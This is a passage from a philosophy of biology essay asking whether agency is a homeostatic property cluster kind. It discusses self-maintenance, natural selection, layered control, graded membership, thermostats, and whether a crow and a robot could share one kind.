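Fulda does not apply his comparison to cluster kinds, but it is relevant to them. If self-maintenance defines agency, then the statement that agents maintain themselves has no exceptions, and agency has something like an essence. If self-maintenance is a cause of agency, the statement is an empirical generalization, and self-maintenance can serve as the mechanism behind a cluster. Boyd's theory falls between the two, because mechanisms can be part of a kind's definition without being required of every member. The dynamical account suits the cluster view better,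 but the less it matters what produces the pattern, the less reason there is to expect a system with the pattern to have the rest of the cluster.

### Natural selection and common descent

Potter and Mitchell trace norms to evolution. Suppose that some ancient bacteria happened to move towards a nutrient and others did not. Those that did were more likely to survive and pass on the response. A present-day bacterium is set up to treat the nutrient as good because the nutrient helped its ancestors survive. On this view, a bacterium assembled in a laboratory would have no norms of this sort, because it would have no ancestors. Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, would find norms in any cell that could starve.

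Selection also helps explain why standards apply to the whole organism. A bacterium survives and reproduces as a whole, so selection favours parts, such as the flagellum, that serve it. Potter and Mitchell extend the argument to animals. Most of an animal's cells leave no descendants after it dies, and their genes reach the next generation only through eggs and sperm. Selection therefore favours bodies whose cells work for the whole. This arrangement breaks down in cancer, when selection among the cells of one body favours those that divide in ways that harm the body.

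If this is right, selection ties together norms, integration, flexible pursuit of goals and at least some coherence across a population over many generations. It won't repair a bacterium whose flagella have failed, although that bacterium may leave fewer offspring. Learning has some of the same effect within a single life, as Potter and Mitchell note, because an animal becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit it and less likely to repeat those that harm it.

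This explanation has two gaps. Selection needs things that already persist and reproduce, so it cannot explain how the first self-maintaining boundary arose. It also preserves a combination of properties only while that combination is advantageous. Rails on the atoll of Aldabra have repeatedly evolved into flightless birds. If selection removes flight when its benefits no longer justify the resources it uses, it could do the same to any other capacity for action that takes resources to maintain.

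Common descent adds a more passive explanation. Organisms share much of their basic machinery because they inherited it, whether or not its parts still support one another. This shared inheritance makes predictions from one relative to another fairly reliable, but it would not support predictions about a robot or a cell with a separate origin. Fulda leaves evolution out of his account, assuming that a living organism's purposes can be understood independently of natural selection.

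### Layers of control

A third kind of mechanism depends on how a system is arranged inside. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, hold that something pursues a goal when a larger structure, which they call a field, surrounds and guides it. Their main example is a dung beetle, which uses the polarized light of the sky to keep a straight course as it leaves a dung pile with its ball. When experimenters blocked beetles' upward view with headshields, the beetles could no longer navigate away from the pile.

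For Babcock and McShea, agency is control in which the field and what it guides both lie inside the system. A swimmer carried away from shore by a rip current does not show agency in that movement, because the current controls it. If she swims the same distance to escape noisy children, she is directed by her own wants, which they think of as large patterns of brain activity that guide smaller centres of motor control. A beetle has more agency than a bacterium because it has more layers, and more sets of layers working side by side. They add that a deep hierarchy makes a high degree of agency likely but does not guarantee it.

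Layered control would keep activity from within, regulation and some integration together in one system. If a signal has to pass through several internal stages, each of which can alter it, outside events will rarely determine the system's behaviour on their own, and the system can combine information from several sources. Layered control depends on a boundary. Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, argues that "internal control" has no real meaning unless a causal boundary separates inside from outside. Babcock and McShea accept that agency becomes uncertain when the boundary is uncertain, as in an insect colony whose members are partly individuals and partly components.

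Layered control leaves out norms. Babcock and McShea say that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external then directs it, even though it will eventually starve. They expect Moreno and Mossio to deny that such aimless swimming is agency. They also attribute some agency to hurricanes, in which the rotating mass of air directs the eye and the eye wall within it. Their account does not imply that anything can go well or badly for the hurricane. If they are right about these cases, control and norms are separate properties that often occur together in organisms, and something other than layered control has to explain why. Natural selection could explain it, since a lineage of well-controlled organisms that ignored food would not last.

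### Keeping goals consistent

The processes that produce coherence, the last property on the list, may also help hold the other properties together. According to Shea, the threat of incoherence grows as a system gets better at choosing and controlling its behaviour. An animal with twenty goals and a flexible way of pursuing each can waste all its effort by pursuing some at the expense of others, which can't happen to an animal with one goal. More sophisticated goal pursuit therefore requires more coherence, and systems that are advanced in only one of the two should do badly.

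This gives a reason to expect the two properties together, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that keeps them together, since many systems lack what they need. Shea himself observes that substantial incoherence is normal in human action. A complete explanation also requires a process that produces coherence where it is useful. Natural selection is one possibility, because animals that undo their own work leave fewer offspring.

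Another possible mechanism operates within a single system. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023) measures agency by how well a system resolves "frustrations" between its parts, which requires giving up short-term gains or tolerating short-term stress for a better result later. This ability can belong to the system itself if it comes from experience that changes how the parts are related, even without a reward signal for the whole system. Coherence could therefore, in principle, arise from interactions between the parts. *From Negentropy to Norms* adds the requirement that an agent have a common internal format for weighing different considerations, as a shopper compares unlike goods by price.

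These processes would link coherence to integration and to the effective pursuit of several goals. They don't explain the boundary or why the system has these goals and not others, since a fully consistent system could still have the goal of starving itself. There is also little for them to explain in a bacterium, so they may matter only in more complex members of the kind.

There is also a dispute about whether coherence is a separate property. On what Shea calls an instrumentalist view, to have goals is to behave in a certain pattern, and behaviour with no consistency would not count as pursuing goals. Flexible pursuit would then always require some coherence. On a realist view, goals are internal states that exist whether or not they fit together, so coherence is an additional fact about the system. The cluster view needs something like the realist view, because a mechanism can't explain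 a connection that holds by definition.

### Do the properties occur together in organisms?

Very different organisms pursue goals flexibly. Fulda compares a cheetah chasing a gazelle with an amoeba chasing a paramecium. He also cites experiments on *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled organism that switches between several ways of avoiding an irritant in a non-random order. Each of these organisms also has a boundary and an active metabolism, and can be harmed. The examples suggest that these properties occur together, but Fulda picked them because they illustrate agency, so they don't show how often one property occurs without the others.

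In Fulda's own example of white blood cells, neutrophils pursue bacteria much as an amoeba pursues its prey, though they do it to protect the body rather than to feed themselves. Their pursuit is flexible, but the standard of success seems to belong to the larger organism. One could say that the body is the agent and the neutrophil is one of its parts, but someone who watched only the chase would have no reason to treat the neutrophil and the amoeba differently.

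Plants also have some of these properties without others. A young sunflower follows the sun, repairs itself and adjusts its growth to light and water, so it regulates its interactions with its surroundings and has much to gain or lose. But it has no nervous system, and many plants, such as the aspens in a clonal grove, have less definite boundaries than animals. This suggests that norms and regulation do not require a sharply bounded individual.

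Sponges maintain themselves but show very little behaviour. An adult sponge stays in one place and filters food from the water that its cells drive through it. It has no nerves or muscles, but it can adjust the flow. If someone presses certain sponges through a fine sieve, the separated cells can regroup into a working sponge, so these sponges are capable of extensive self-repair even though their individuality is rather loose.

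Parasites show that evolution can remove parts of a cluster. A tapeworm has no gut, because its host digests the food and the worm absorbs it through its skin. It still moves and maintains its own tissues, but it relies on its host for much of the work of finding and processing food. Viruses lack even a metabolism of their own. All these cases fit a cluster kind, but they fit a mere family resemblance equally well.

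Only comparative data would make it possible to decide between these possibilities, and the works discussed here contain none. The obvious study would score a broad sample of species on all seven properties and test whether a high score on one predicted high scores on the rest. Some of the tools already exist, including mathematical measures of individuality, autonomy and integration that Potter and Mitchell point to. They also report brain-imaging research in which task-specific activity amounted to only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas, which is a rough measure of how much activity starts inside the organism. There is no equally obvious measure of coherence, or of whether a standard belongs to the whole organism.

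Even a good survey would have to account for shared ancestry. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor, so features they all share, such as a membrane and a metabolism, may have come together only once. Species that inherited the same combination are not independent cases. The useful evidence would come from properties that lineages gained or lost separately. For example, if animals repeatedly evolved better coherence after evolving more flexible behaviour, that would support Shea's connection between the two.

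Some biologists doubt that the topic has scientific value. DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, call the case for a distinctive "agency perspective" theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. They are criticizing people who claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, agrees that such claims would be bold and need strong proof, but thinks that DiFrisco and Gawne's target is broad. Their criticism largely does not apply to the cluster view, which uses mechanisms and selection to explain why the properties occur together. The complaint in their subtitle, that agency is a concept "without a research program", is harder to dismiss. A cluster theorist could answer it by measuring a few of the properties in an unfamiliar organism and correctly predicting the others.

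## How can membership be a matter of degree without making everything an agent?

Many people who write about biological agency think it comes in degrees. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell warns against using a definition to sort things into agents and non-agents, because he doesn't think agency is all or nothing. A cluster theorist can agree, since a cluster kind has no property that every member must have. But "agency comes in degrees" can mean several things, and Boyd's theory does not support all of them. The claim also invites the objection that if a bacterium is an agent to some degree, it is hard to see why a thermostat isn't.

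### Three meanings of "graded"

When people say that one thing has more agency than another, they sometimes mean that it has more of a single property. When Babcock and McShea credit a beetle with more agency than a bacterium, they are comparing how many layers of internal control each has. This difference doesn't make the beetle more fully a member of the kind, just as a forty-year-old is no more fully an adult than a twenty-year-old.

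People who call membership graded may also mean that one thing has more of the cluster's properties than another. A sponge maintains itself but does very little, and a neutrophil hunts well, but the standard for its success seems to belong to the whole body. Each lacks something that a cheetah has. It doesn't follow that either is less fully an agent, because an albino drake lacks the green head and is as much a mallard as any other drake.

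"Graded" can also refer to indeterminate membership, as with a duck of such mixed ancestry that no fact determines whether it is a mallard. This isn't a matter of degree either, because saying that there is no answer is different from saying that the bird is a mallard to some degree.

Graded membership, in which things belong to a kind more or less fully, is a further claim. Psychologists have debated a similar claim about everyday concepts. In *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, Hampton (2007) notes that English speakers find robins more typical birds than penguins, yet almost everyone agrees that both are birds. Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded that typicality and membership reflect different psychological processes. Hampton thinks both can depend on how similar an item is to people's idea of the category. In his model, typicality keeps rising as similarity increases,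 while membership stays near 0 for very dissimilar items, climbs through a borderline region and levels off at 1. Robins and penguins are both similar enough to the idea of a bird to count fully as birds, but robins are more similar and therefore more typical. The model closely fits judgments that other psychologists had collected about 482 items in 17 categories.

A bacterium might therefore be an atypical but full member of the kind, as a penguin is among birds, or it might be a borderline case. Knowing that it has less agency than a beetle doesn't settle which. Hampton's data can't settle it either, because he measures degree of membership by the share of people who say that an item belongs. If 60% of people called bacteria agents, we would learn how people use the word but little about a natural kind, in which membership depends on causal structure.

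### Why Boyd's clauses give no scale

Boyd argues for indeterminate membership. In clauses vi and vii, on things with missing properties or mechanisms, he wants theory to weigh each absence in order to decide whether something belongs, not to score how fully it belongs. In clause viii, he says that some cases will have no answer if we have to choose between yes and no. This leaves room for an answer in degrees, but he doesn't provide one there or in clause ix, which explains what makes the kind natural.

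Clause x explains why Boyd would rather leave the boundary vague. Suppose an agent were defined as anything that can get back on course after at least three sorts of disturbance. An amoeba that could cope with three would be an agent, and an otherwise similar amoeba that could cope with only two would not, although biologists would explain their behaviour in the same way. A car's cruise control would also be an agent, because it copes with hills, headwinds and extra passengers. The definition would separate things with similar causes and group together things with different ones, so it would be less useful than the vaguer term for predicting the other properties of agents.

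This argument assumes that no sharp causal difference exists between agents and non-agents. If biologists discovered a feature of agents as decisive as gold's 79 protons, a precise definition would improve predictions, and agency would have an essence.

Anyone who claims that membership comes in degrees has to say how to measure them. In *What is Graded Membership?*, Decock and Douven report that earlier work had not satisfactorily explained what graded membership is or described in detail how to determine its degrees. They propose a procedure that treats concepts as regions in a space of qualities. Red, for example, is a region of the space of colours. This is promising for colours because psychologists have measured how similar people find different shades.

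Nobody has a comparable space for agency. A scale that gave most weight to having one's own standards of success could rank a sponge above a neutrophil, and one that gave most weight to flexible pursuit could reverse the order. A cluster theorist might instead weight each property by how many of the others fail without it. A bacterium's membrane would then count for much more than its flagella. Boyd's clauses allow such a scale but don't require it, and the weights could differ from one environment to another.

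### Reliable generalizations with a vague boundary

A kind can support good predictions even if some of its members are doubtful. Suppose a researcher studies 200 systems of many sorts. Of these, 100 pursue goals flexibly, and 90 of those also plan. Only 10 of the other 100 plan. If she picks a system at random, the chance that it plans is 50%. Once she sees it pursue a goal flexibly, the chance rises to 90%.

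Suppose also that a mechanism links the two properties, and that it is only partly present in 20 of the flexible systems.

| Invented group | Systems | Systems that plan | Share that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible, full mechanism (core cases) | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| Flexible, partial mechanism (borderline cases) | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Not flexible | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The generalization from flexible pursuit to planning holds overall but is weaker for borderline systems. For these, it makes the researcher only slightly more confident that the system plans than she was before she knew anything about it. She can tell where to rely on the generalization if she knows about the mechanism. With only a list of typical features, she will expect the generalization to hold 90% of the time for every kind of case, which is too low for core cases and much too high for borderline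 ones.

A sharp boundary wouldn't help her. If she counts the 20 borderline systems as members, 90% of members and 10% of non-members plan. If she excludes them, 97.5% of members plan, but so do 22 of the 120 non-members, or about 18%. The difference between members and non-members is about 80 percentage points either way. She keeps more information by treating the 20 as a separate group, which is close to Boyd's advice to describe borderline cases rather than decide whether they are members.

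The 60% in the table is the share of borderline systems that plan (12 of 20), not the degree to which any one of them is an agent.

The example also depends on there being few borderline cases. If 60 of the 100 flexible systems had the partial mechanism and the rates stayed the same, only 75 of the 100 would plan. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, describe a common worry that the boundaries of cluster kinds are indeterminate, so theorists have to decide what belongs. In the example, that decision affects only the 20 borderline cases and not the 80 core ones, but the worry would be justified if nearly every case were borderline.

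### Godfrey-Smith's space of clear and marginal cases

Biologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a group reproduces or only its members do. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2009) gives the example of a buffalo herd that grows and then splits in two. If one says that only the buffalo have reproduced, someone could also say that a human birth is only cells reproducing and taking on a certain arrangement.

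Godfrey-Smith's solution is to treat reproduction by collectives as something that varies along several dimensions. By a collective he means an entity whose parts can reproduce largely through their own resources. As Wilson and Barker show in their summary, he places collectives in a space with three dimensions, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Bottleneck (B)** is how far each new generation begins from something small, ideally a single cell.
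- **Reproductive specialization (G)** is how far the work of producing the next generation falls to only some of the parts.
- **Integration (I)** covers the division of labour, how much the parts depend on one another, and whether the collective keeps up a boundary.

Humans score high on all three. Each of us began as one cell, only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation, and our organs cannot live on their own. A buffalo herd is at the other extreme.

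The cases in between vary in several respects. An oak that grew from an acorn had a narrow beginning, while an aspen trunk that rose from shared roots did not, although both are trees. Slime moulds consist of amoebae that live separately while food is plentiful. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands join to form a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and grows into a structure that releases some of the cells as spores. The slug is quite well integrated, but only temporarily, and it forms from many separate cells rather than growing from one. Godfrey-Smith's *Philosophy of Biology* describes some sea anemones that form mats in which some members reproduce and others fight rival colonies. These mats have some division of labour but very partial integration, because each anemone interacts only with its neighbours.

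This space can rank some cases without weighting the dimensions. Humans are higher than buffalo herds on every dimension, so they are the clearer case of a collective that reproduces. When one collective has a narrower bottleneck and another is better integrated, the space alone doesn't determine which is the clearer case. The same approach would give a modest version of graded membership for agency, though Godfrey-Smith does not develop one here. It might rank a cheetah as a clearer case of an agent than a sponge, without ranking the sponge against a neutrophil.

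The three dimensions allow any combination of values, but a cluster theorist expects real cases to concentrate in certain regions of the space because mechanisms link the properties. If agents were spread evenly through the space, each would still have a definite position. But we could not use an agent's value on one dimension to predict its values on the others, so agents would not form a cluster kind.

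A view that allows degrees can still exclude things. Godfrey-Smith calls his view of reproduction permissive, and he is willing to say that a lichen reproduces, in addition to the fungus and algae that compose it. But he thinks it would be a stretch to say that a goby, a small fish, reproduces as a unit with the shrimp it shares a burrow with.

### Is every living thing an agent?

A graded concept can still exclude things, because many differences that are each too small to matter can add up to one that does. Hampton describes the ancient paradox in which adding a tenth of a millimetre never turns someone who is not tall into someone who is. If that were always true, nobody would be tall. It would be the same mistake to argue that thermostats are agents because one can get from a cheetah to a thermostat by removing a little flexibility at a time.

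Graded membership also doesn't imply that everything is a member to some degree, since that depends on the scale. One of Hampton's illustrative curves, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), gets close to 0 without reaching it. If x measured similarity to a typical agent, even a stone would be an agent to some tiny degree. Hampton suggests that a scale that includes 0 and 1 probably makes more sense, and on such a scale a stone can score exactly 0.

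The disagreement is then about where agency begins. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) put it at the beginning of life, writing that "There is no life without agency." They define agency as an organism's overall autonomous activity to maintain its life functions, to establish and defend its relative independence, and to operate in its environment. They distinguish five levels:

- organismic agency, which includes metabolism and keeping up a boundary
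- ontogenetic agency, the directed process of growth and maturation
- directed agency, such as reflexes, instincts and a bacterium's movement towards food
- directed agency with extended flexibility, in which an animal chooses between ways of reaching a goal
- agency with a preconceived goal, as when people plan for next year.

They expect no sharp boundaries between the last three levels. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms mostly show organismic and directed agency, although researchers have also described simple decision-making in bacteria.

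Other writers define agency more narrowly. Moreno and his colleagues count a cell's dealings with its surroundings as agency but not its internal upkeep, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello traces agency back only as far as reptiles. Rosslenbroich and colleagues reply that upkeep is itself an activity. For example, a cell adds fats that make its membrane more fluid when it begins to stiffen, and fats that firm it up when it becomes too loose. They also disagree with Barandiaran and colleagues about whether a kitten is the agent when its mother warms it. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that it is, but Rosslenbroich and colleagues think that the kitten acts by choosing to stay.

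Their examples show that living things are constantly active, which hardly anyone disputes. Whether this activity is agency depends on the definition, and theirs counts maintaining life functions as agency. They also equate being alive with being active, at least periodically. So "no life without agency" is nearly true by definition. This doesn't help a cluster theorist, who needs properties that could occur separately and a mechanism that explains why they usually occur together.

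Knowing that something has the lowest level of agency also tells us little about whether it has the others. Oaks and lions both have organismic agency, but only lions hunt. According to Rosslenbroich and colleagues, a lion combines many behaviours flexibly in a hunt, but a lion that has just eaten doesn't plan to hunt the day after tomorrow. They find such planning regularly only in humans, though some apes and birds show early signs of it. If they are right, flexible pursuit is weak evidence of planning in animals. The 90% in the invented example would then be much too high, and long-term planning would be an ability of a few members rather than one to expect of agents in general.

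Critics of biological agency object to this breadth. *Biological agency* criticizes accounts that attribute agency to all organisms, even the simplest and those without a nervous system. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine that "agency" often seems to be only a fancy synonym for plasticity, the ability to respond to the same stimulus in different ways. The five levels partly answer these critics, because using them doesn't require crediting an oak with an imagined goal. But the levels then provide most of the explanation, so it is less clear what biologists gain by calling the oak an agent.

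### Bacteria, viruses, flames and thermostats

The cluster view doesn't have to limit agency to living things. It can instead require that the properties of agency occur together because of the right sort of process, so that resembling an agent isn't enough. Bacteria meet this requirement fairly easily, since self-maintenance and natural selection help explain why a cell that swims towards food also has a boundary and can starve. Bacteria are atypical because they don't plan for the future and have few goals to reconcile. Whether they are also less than full members depends on the missing scale for measuring membership.

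Viruses fit the agency cluster much less well. Rosslenbroich and colleagues hold that agency requires at least a functioning cell, which would exclude viruses, though they don't discuss viruses themselves. Wilson and Barker compare viruses with sterile worker insects, since both depend on the reproductive machinery of others. A bacterium, by contrast, is Godfrey-Smith's standard example of something that reproduces largely "under [its] own steam". Natural selection has shaped viruses, so one of the mechanisms that might hold the agency cluster together has acted on them. But a virus particle outside a cell doesn't repair itself or regulate its surroundings. It has an agent's history of selection but few of an agent's properties, and Boyd's advice to describe such a case without ruling on it seems sensible.

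A candle flame sustains itself. Its heat turns wax into vapour, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and the rising gas draws in fresh air. The flame also regains its shape after a draught. Its behaviour helps to maintain the process that produces it, so it seems to fit the constitutive account of agency, which Virenque and Mossio (2023) defend. They could exclude the flame by saying that it lacks the relevant kind of organization, because it doesn't make the wick or the wax, whereas a cell makes its own membrane and enzymes.

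A cluster theorist can point out that a candle flame has few of the properties in the cluster. The flame doesn't change how it burns to save wax, and it has no other way of reaching a goal when the usual one fails. Philip Ball makes a similar point about hurricanes in Quanta Magazine. Like organisms, they stay ordered while energy and matter flow through them, but they have no goals.

Thermostats are a harder case because they show the marks of flexible goal pursuit. A thermostat that controls both a heater and a cooler can bring a room to 20°C from above or below, and it corrects the temperature after someone opens a window. A cluster theorist can't dismiss this as resemblance without a mechanism, because a thermostat compares the measured temperature with the set temperature and acts to reduce the difference. This feedback is homeostasis in a more literal sense than interbreeding among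 ducks, and the cell that adjusts its membrane uses feedback too. Babcock and McShea base their account of agency on a general theory of goal-directed systems, so they can't exclude a thermostat merely because it isn't alive.

A better reply is that the mechanism in a cluster kind has to keep the cluster's own properties together. A thermostat's feedback keeps a room at a steady temperature, but it doesn't maintain the thermostat. If the sensor begins to read five degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20°C will hold the room at 15°C. A cell's feedback, by contrast, helps to preserve the membrane that the rest of its activity depends on. Knowing that a cell regulates its membrane therefore gives us reason to expect other agent-like properties, while knowing that a device regulates temperature does not. This requirement excludes ordinary thermostats without assuming that agents must be alive.

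But the objection to counting thermostats as agents is now that they have the wrong mechanism, and the reply gives no exact test for the right one. An engineer could add a spare sensor and a circuit that switches to it when the main one fails, then a battery that the device recharges when it runs low. Each addition would use feedback to protect something the device depends on. There may be no exact point at which the device becomes an agent. Boyd's theory allows this, but without such a point, feedback alone can't separate agents from other things.

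Manufacturing poses a harder problem for the cluster account. A thermostat's sensor, switch and temperature setting reliably occur together because manufacturers assemble them, and a technician can replace whichever part fails. Boyd requires a causal reason why properties occur together, but he doesn't say that the cause must lie inside each member. Interbreeding, for example, helps keep a duck species' shared properties together, and it is partly external to any one duck. A cluster theorist who thinks that an agent must keep its own properties together therefore needs a separate argument for that restriction.

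## Must all members of a kind share one mechanism?

Boyd's theory requires that something cause the properties of a kind to occur together, but the cause might differ between agents of different origins. Imagine a crow that looks for food in a park and a robot that clears the park's litter, both with all seven of the agent-like properties listed earlier. The robot patches punctures in its casing, starts its rounds without a command, and takes another path when one is blocked. It leaves a distant piece of litter alone if fetching it would drain the battery. Suppose too that things can go well or badly for the robot, though some philosophers would deny that this is possible for any machine. The crow has these properties because of metabolism, natural selection and learning. The robot has them because its designers chose them and a control program keeps them working. Philosophers disagree about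 whether such a pair could belong to one kind.

### Craver's rule

In 2009 the philosopher Carl Craver derived a rule for revising classifications from Boyd's theory. Under this rule, we split a cluster if more than one mechanism explains it, so that each new kind has one mechanism, and we lump two supposed kinds together if a single mechanism explains both. Onishi and Serpico (2021) illustrate the rule with psychiatry in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*. Psychiatrists would split schizophrenia if they found two kinds of mechanism behind it, and would merge major and minor depression if they found only one. The rule suits medicine because a drug that acts on one mechanism may not help a patient whose similar symptoms have another cause. De Canson similarly argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that the disease process behind a set of symptoms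 is a mechanism, so diseases form the kind of cluster Boyd described.

The rule seems to put the crow and the robot in different kinds. But Craver argued that it can't classify things independently of our interests, because we have to decide what counts as one mechanism.

Whether two things share a mechanism depends on how much detail we include in describing it. Described in detail, the crow's mechanism involves neurons and hormones and the robot's involves processors and motors, so we should put them in separate kinds. More abstractly, both compare their situation with a goal and act to reduce the difference, so we should group them together, perhaps with the thermostat. Including every detail doesn't solve the problem, because no two crows have exactly the same brain and each would be its own kind. Craver adds that we can't dismiss the differences between crows as too small to matter,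 since what matters depends on what we want to know.

Mechanisms also lack clear boundaries. The crow may have learned some of its habits from its parents, and the robot relies on a technician. Whether the parents and the technician are parts of the mechanism or only conditions for it depends on what we are trying to explain. Craver wrote that without reference to purposes, "there is no principle for dividing the organism into working parts".

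The process that produced something may also differ from the process that keeps it going. People acquire HIV in several ways and end up with the same disease, whereas late-stage syphilis can take different forms although the original cause is the same. If engineers copied a crow's neural circuits into the robot's processor, we would group the crow and the robot together based on how they work, but separate them based on how they came to work that way.

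Craver also found that the rule leads to a regress. To apply it, we must know when two mechanisms are of the same kind. If the answer is that a single kind of mechanism explains them both, we have to ask the same question about the mechanisms that explain them. Slater (2014) points out in *Natural Kindness* that if each kind were tied to one particular mechanism instead of a type of mechanism, the liver cells in his body and those in his wife's would belong to different kinds, because different bodies maintain them.

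Classification still isn't arbitrary, because, as Onishi and Serpico point out, people choose its purpose but the world determines whether it serves that purpose. A park manager who wants to know whether a low fence will keep something out of a flower bed can reasonably group the crow with the robot, but a vet can't. Brigandt's *How to philosophically tackle kinds without talking about natural kinds* recommends studying every kind together with the aims it serves. Boyd's accommodation thesis already ties kinds to what people want to infer, so Craver's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped for a single list of kinds free of human interests than it is for Boyd.

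### Several mechanisms in one kind

Boyd allowed a kind to have more than one mechanism. His list for species has at least six, including gene exchange and the effects of organisms on their own niches.

This is a good reply to the rule as Craver stated it, but it doesn't settle the case of the crow and the robot. In mallards, interbreeding, shared development and shared selection all act on the same birds, whereas the crow and the robot have different mechanisms from each other.

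Wilson and colleagues take part of that step by arguing that "species" is itself a cluster kind, whose members are the individual species. They expect the mechanisms to differ from one species to another. Marc Ereshefsky had proposed replacing the species category with three categories, defined by interbreeding, common descent and ecological selection. Wilson and colleagues answer that most species fit more than one of these descriptions and that the processes affect one another. They would treat forests similarly. If three forests are alike in ways that interest ecologists but share no set of necessary properties, a pluralist might recognize three kinds of forest, while Wilson and colleagues would allow one broader kind.

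They also accept that quite different arrangements might serve the same function as one mechanism, which is one reason they usually leave mechanisms out of a kind's definition. Their version of the theory can therefore include the robot more easily than Craver's rule can. But the mechanisms in their examples overlap. An asexual species lacks interbreeding, for instance, but still has common descent and shared development. The mechanisms of the crow and the robot overlap only if we describe them very abstractly, for example by saying that engineers who scrap bad prototypes play the role of natural selection. We would then need to know how abstract a description may be, which was Craver's question.

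### Slater's stable clusters

Slater would drop mechanisms from the account of what a kind is, although he agrees that scientists often learn a good deal by looking for them. He argues that a mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient for a cluster to be useful for prediction.

To show that a homeostatic mechanism isn't sufficient for stability, Slater describes a guest room with its own thermostat. The thermostat is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism, but if the wiring is faulty, the guests may still be cold. Even if it works throughout their stay, it explains the steady temperature only together with whatever kept it from shorting out. Slater imagines building a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but something has to keep the robot working. A defender of Boyd could require a mechanism that is reliable in the circumstances that matter. Slater thinks this defender has adopted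 his view, because the account now depends on stability.

Slater argues that mechanisms aren't necessary, using two fruit flies, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Biologists at first thought them physically identical, but they are separate species that don't interbreed. If the whole genus is a natural kind, interbreeding can't explain why its properties go together across species. Slater thinks they go together because the flies inherited them and little has disturbed them since, and he doesn't consider an absence of disturbance a homeostatic mechanism. He also objects to counting faithful copying in reproduction as one, because it keeps a cluster together only when selection and drift don't break it up.

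This argument is weaker than the one about the thermostat. Ereshefsky and Reydon note that Boyd uses "mechanism" for anything that causes properties to cluster repeatedly, in the broadest sense of "cause". Inheritance is such a cause, even though it sometimes fails.

Slater requires what he calls cliquish stability instead of mechanisms. A cluster is stable in this sense if a thing that has some of its properties is likely to have the whole cluster. Similarly, if you see three members of a five-person clique at the mall, the other two are probably there as well, however briefly they stay. A particular thing can lose all the properties at once, as a protein does when it overheats, without making the cluster less stable.

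The connections also have to survive changes of circumstance. Let φ be the whole cluster and φ₁, φ₂ and so on be parts of it. In slightly simplified notation, Slater requires that for every relevant supposition p,

p □→ ((φ₁x ⇒ φx) ∧ (φ₂x ⇒ φx) ∧ …)

The symbol "□→" means "if this were so, then", and "⇒" means "makes it probable that". He applies the same requirement to several suppositions made one after another.

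The relevant suppositions depend on the field. In an example Slater borrows from the philosopher Marc Lange, anthropologists believe that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A, because the small group they descend from happened to lack type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have made this generalization false. A doctor about to give a transfusion can ignore that possibility, so the generalization is stable for medical purposes.

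Slater's account could put the crow and the robot in one kind, but a single robot wouldn't be enough evidence. Suppose there are thousands of robots, that 95% of those that pursue goals flexibly also repair their casings, and that a similar share of flexible crows heal their skin. Next year the manufacturer could leave out the repair arm to save money, and the robots would be just as flexible. Someone who manages this year's robots can still treat the cluster as stable, but someone who wants to generalize about machines can't, because small decisions like this would break the connection. In crows, separating flexible behaviour from the ability to heal would take a much larger change.

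Onishi and Serpico object that stability gives no reason to expect members of a kind to share undiscovered properties. Burrows and Sutton reported in 2013 that a young planthopper, a small jumping insect, has tiny gears that synchronize its hind legs. We can reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the same gears. Onishi and Serpico argue that we expect this because such a complex structure must have some genetic, developmental or selective cause that the other insects share, not because the properties we already know about form a stable cluster.

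Slater could reply that organs found in one insect have nearly always been found in the rest of its species, and that this record is evidence even if we know nothing about the cause. This reply is reasonable for planthoppers, but there is no such record for crows and robots, so the objection succeeds for them. In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire draws the related conclusion that clusters explain why kinds are projectible but explain only part of what makes kinds useful.

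### Males, females and larvae

Drakes and hens differ in regular ways, and so do larvae and adults. In *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History*, Ereshefsky and Matthen (2005) object that shared properties can't account for such differences. They conclude that biologists need to recognize "heterostatic" mechanisms, which maintain differences, as well as homeostatic ones.

A cluster theorist can't treat these differences as ordinary exceptions, because a worker ant is not a defective queen. Martínez adds in *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* that in some species the sexes have very little in common. He doubts that the properties shared by male and female triplewart seadevils, a type of anglerfish, would be enough to distinguish the species from its relatives.

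Wilson and colleagues appeal to conditional properties, such as having a green head if male. They also point out that an organism belongs to several kinds at once. For example, some facts about a gorilla are best explained by her being female, or a female gorilla, rather than just by her being a gorilla.

Ereshefsky and Reydon, following Magnus, answer that no biological mechanism supports the conditional about the green head, and that one could just as well say it of the Eiffel Tower. Unlike the tower, however, a duck develops. In many turtles, nest temperature determines an embryo's sex, so the same egg could literally have hatched as a male. Such a conditional is harder to interpret for ducks, because their chromosomes fix their sex at fertilization.

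Magnus prefers to identify a kind with everything its mechanism produces. On this view, male and female cats belong to one kind because the same reproductive process produces both. The robot would be excluded, because the mechanism that produces crows does not produce robots. Martínez objects that reproduction also produces mutants, some of which found new species, so a species defined by everything its mechanism produces would include members of other species.

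On Martínez's own proposal, properties occur together if the presence of some changes the probability of others, possibly somewhere else. Most philosophers have assumed that they occur in the same individual. A queen ant makes it more likely that there are workers nearby, and a pupa makes it more likely that there will soon be an adult insect. He writes each connection as a pair, P(p) and P(p | q), the probability of p and its probability given q.

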